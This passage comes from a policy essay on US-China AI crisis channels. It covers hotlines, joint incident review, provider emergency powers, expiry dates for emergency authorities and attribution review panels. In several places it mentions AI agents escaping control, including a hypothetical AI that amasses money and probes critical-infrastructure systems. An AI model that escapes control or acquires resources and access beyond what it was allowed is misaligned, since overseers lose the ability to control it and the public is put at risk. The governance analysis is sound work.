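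The channel would help most with a system that has escaped control. A Chinese general could tell Washington that an agent belonged to the army but that nobody had ordered it to attack, and could identify the servers it was using. Christian Ruhl, a researcher at the charity Founders Pledge, imagined a similar emergency in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024). In his scenario, a third country's civilian AI starts gathering money on stock markets and trying to enter systems linked to critical infrastructure, and the two governments have minutes to respond together.

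American officials would still have to decide whether to believe the caller, because a military that had attacked deliberately could use the same hotline to claim a malfunction. Server addresses and a working shutdown method would be more convincing than an apology. During a deliberate attack on utilities, the hotline might at least let each side explain where it would stop. It would be almost no help with a theft, because the thief would not report it.

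Other hotlines have had mixed results. Ruhl cites the military line between Washington and Beijing, which American officers reportedly used in 2020 to assure China that no surprise attack was coming. He also notes that China has ignored crisis lines, most recently during the 2023 spy balloon dispute. Obama and Putin set up a line for cyber emergencies in 2013, four years before NotPetya. It did not prevent the attack, and there is no public record of either government using it to discuss NotPetya.

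The new channel also covers only China, so it would not help if the accused military were Russian. It may not connect the right people either. The Treasury led the American side of the talks, and 虎嗅网 reports that China had not made clear who would answer for it. The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. If the two efforts stay separate, the official who receives a warning may have to find the commander who is preparing to retaliate.

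If the channel works, the department that runs it could gain influence because it would hear the other side's explanation first. Running it would give the Treasury or the State Department a place in decisions that NSPM-13 largely leaves to the Pentagon.

### Proposals that would limit the new powers

Godek and Elmgren propose a fuller version of the channel in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. The two governments would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents together afterward. They model this on regular talks between the two militaries about encounters at sea, which they think lasted because the subject was narrow and both sides found the meetings useful. The joint review is the most valuable part, because it would give the accused government a chance to produce records before the accuser's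 position became harder to change.

It may also be the hardest part to get. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote after the September agreement that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China would probably not let American investigators examine its army's computers, and the Pentagon would be equally reluctant to let Chinese investigators examine its own.

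Baldoni wants governments to decide in advance what a company may do in an emergency. A provider could revoke an agent's access, isolate it or suspend it on systems the provider controls, as long as these measures were reversible. If stopping the agent required more, public authorities would take over, and entering another country's systems would always need a government's authorization. This would deal with many emergencies before the military had to get involved. It would also keep officials from inventing a company's duties during a crisis, when they are likely to ask for too much.

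Expiry dates address the persistence of emergency powers more directly, because a power lapses unless its supporters win another vote. In 2001 Congress put end dates on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act, passed after the September 11 attacks. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, which suggests that an expiry date can become a formality. But a provision that let the FBI demand business records, and that the NSA had used to collect Americans' phone records, lapsed in March 2020 when Congress and the president could not agree on renewing it.

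Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders proposed a stronger form in the National Security Powers Act of 2021, which did not become law. The bill would have ended new authorizations for the use of military force after two years unless Congress renewed them. The same idea would suit section 1642, which has no end date. Congress could, for example, make each finding about a foreign campaign lapse after six months, so the president would have to review the evidence again.

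Independent review could reduce the risk of acting on a mistaken attribution. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis et al., 2017), a report from the American research institute RAND, proposed an international consortium of experts from companies and universities to investigate major cyberattacks. Governments would not be members, which would make its conclusions more credible abroad. But the consortium would not see intercepted messages or informants' reports, and it could not force an AI developer to hand over its records. In the NotPetya case, it might have confirmed that the makers of KillDisk wrote the malware, but it might not have been able to show that they were GRU officers.

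A review panel inside the government could see that evidence. The nearest precedent is the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and private experts that the Biden administration set up to study major incidents. In 2024 it published a harsh report on security failures at Microsoft that had let Chinese hackers read American officials' email. The board studied how attacks succeeded, not who was responsible. But a similar panel with security clearances could test an attribution before a major operation or shortly after a small one. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, so a new panel would need legal protection.

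Such a panel would have people with no stake in an operation check the reasons for it. This would be most useful when the NSA supplies the evidence, since its director also commands the forces that would act on it. The panel could review a small step like wiping a rented server afterward, but it would need to review something as serious as disabling a foreign power grid beforehand. The review would not require a public accusation, which might expose sources.

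### Signs that would confirm or refute the prediction

Some useful evidence will arrive before any incident. The Pentagon plans to discuss the Autonomous Warfare Command's authorities with Congress by the end of December 2026, and leaks or congressional complaints may reveal any revision of NSPM-13. If the command's authorities or NSPM-13 change in the next few months, a later accusation cannot have caused the change.

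After an accusation against a foreign military, these developments would support the prediction:

- Within about six months, the president or Congress widens what the defense secretary can approve, using language that officials had circulated before the incident.
- Officials cite the accusation while the decision is still open, in hearings, bills or budget requests. In the NotPetya case, the clearest such statement came afterward.
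- New rules for developers go to Commerce, CISA, another civilian agency or the NSA, and Cyber Command's powers stop at foreign networks.
- The new authority is still in force two years later, although the attacks that justified it have ended.

Other developments would count against this prediction. The government might respond to a destructive attack only with indictments, sanctions and seized domains, even though the Pentagon had a plan ready. Congress might give a new power an expiry date and then let it lapse. Or an incident with no foreign culprit, such as another escape by an American company's AI agents, might lead to the same military powers, which would mean that they didn't depend on blaming a foreign military.

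The clearest break with the 2018 precedent would be a law or order that let Cyber Command direct an American developer, for instance by taking over the company's response to an attack. A less visible change is more likely. The NSA could make its voluntary tests compulsory, and its director, who also leads Cyber Command, could use the results to plan Cyber Command's operations. The June 2026 order left the voluntary framework to set limits on how the government may use its access to developers' models. If officials loosen those limits after an accusation, the director will have gained influence over both foreign networks and American developers, even if no law gives Cyber Command any power at home.
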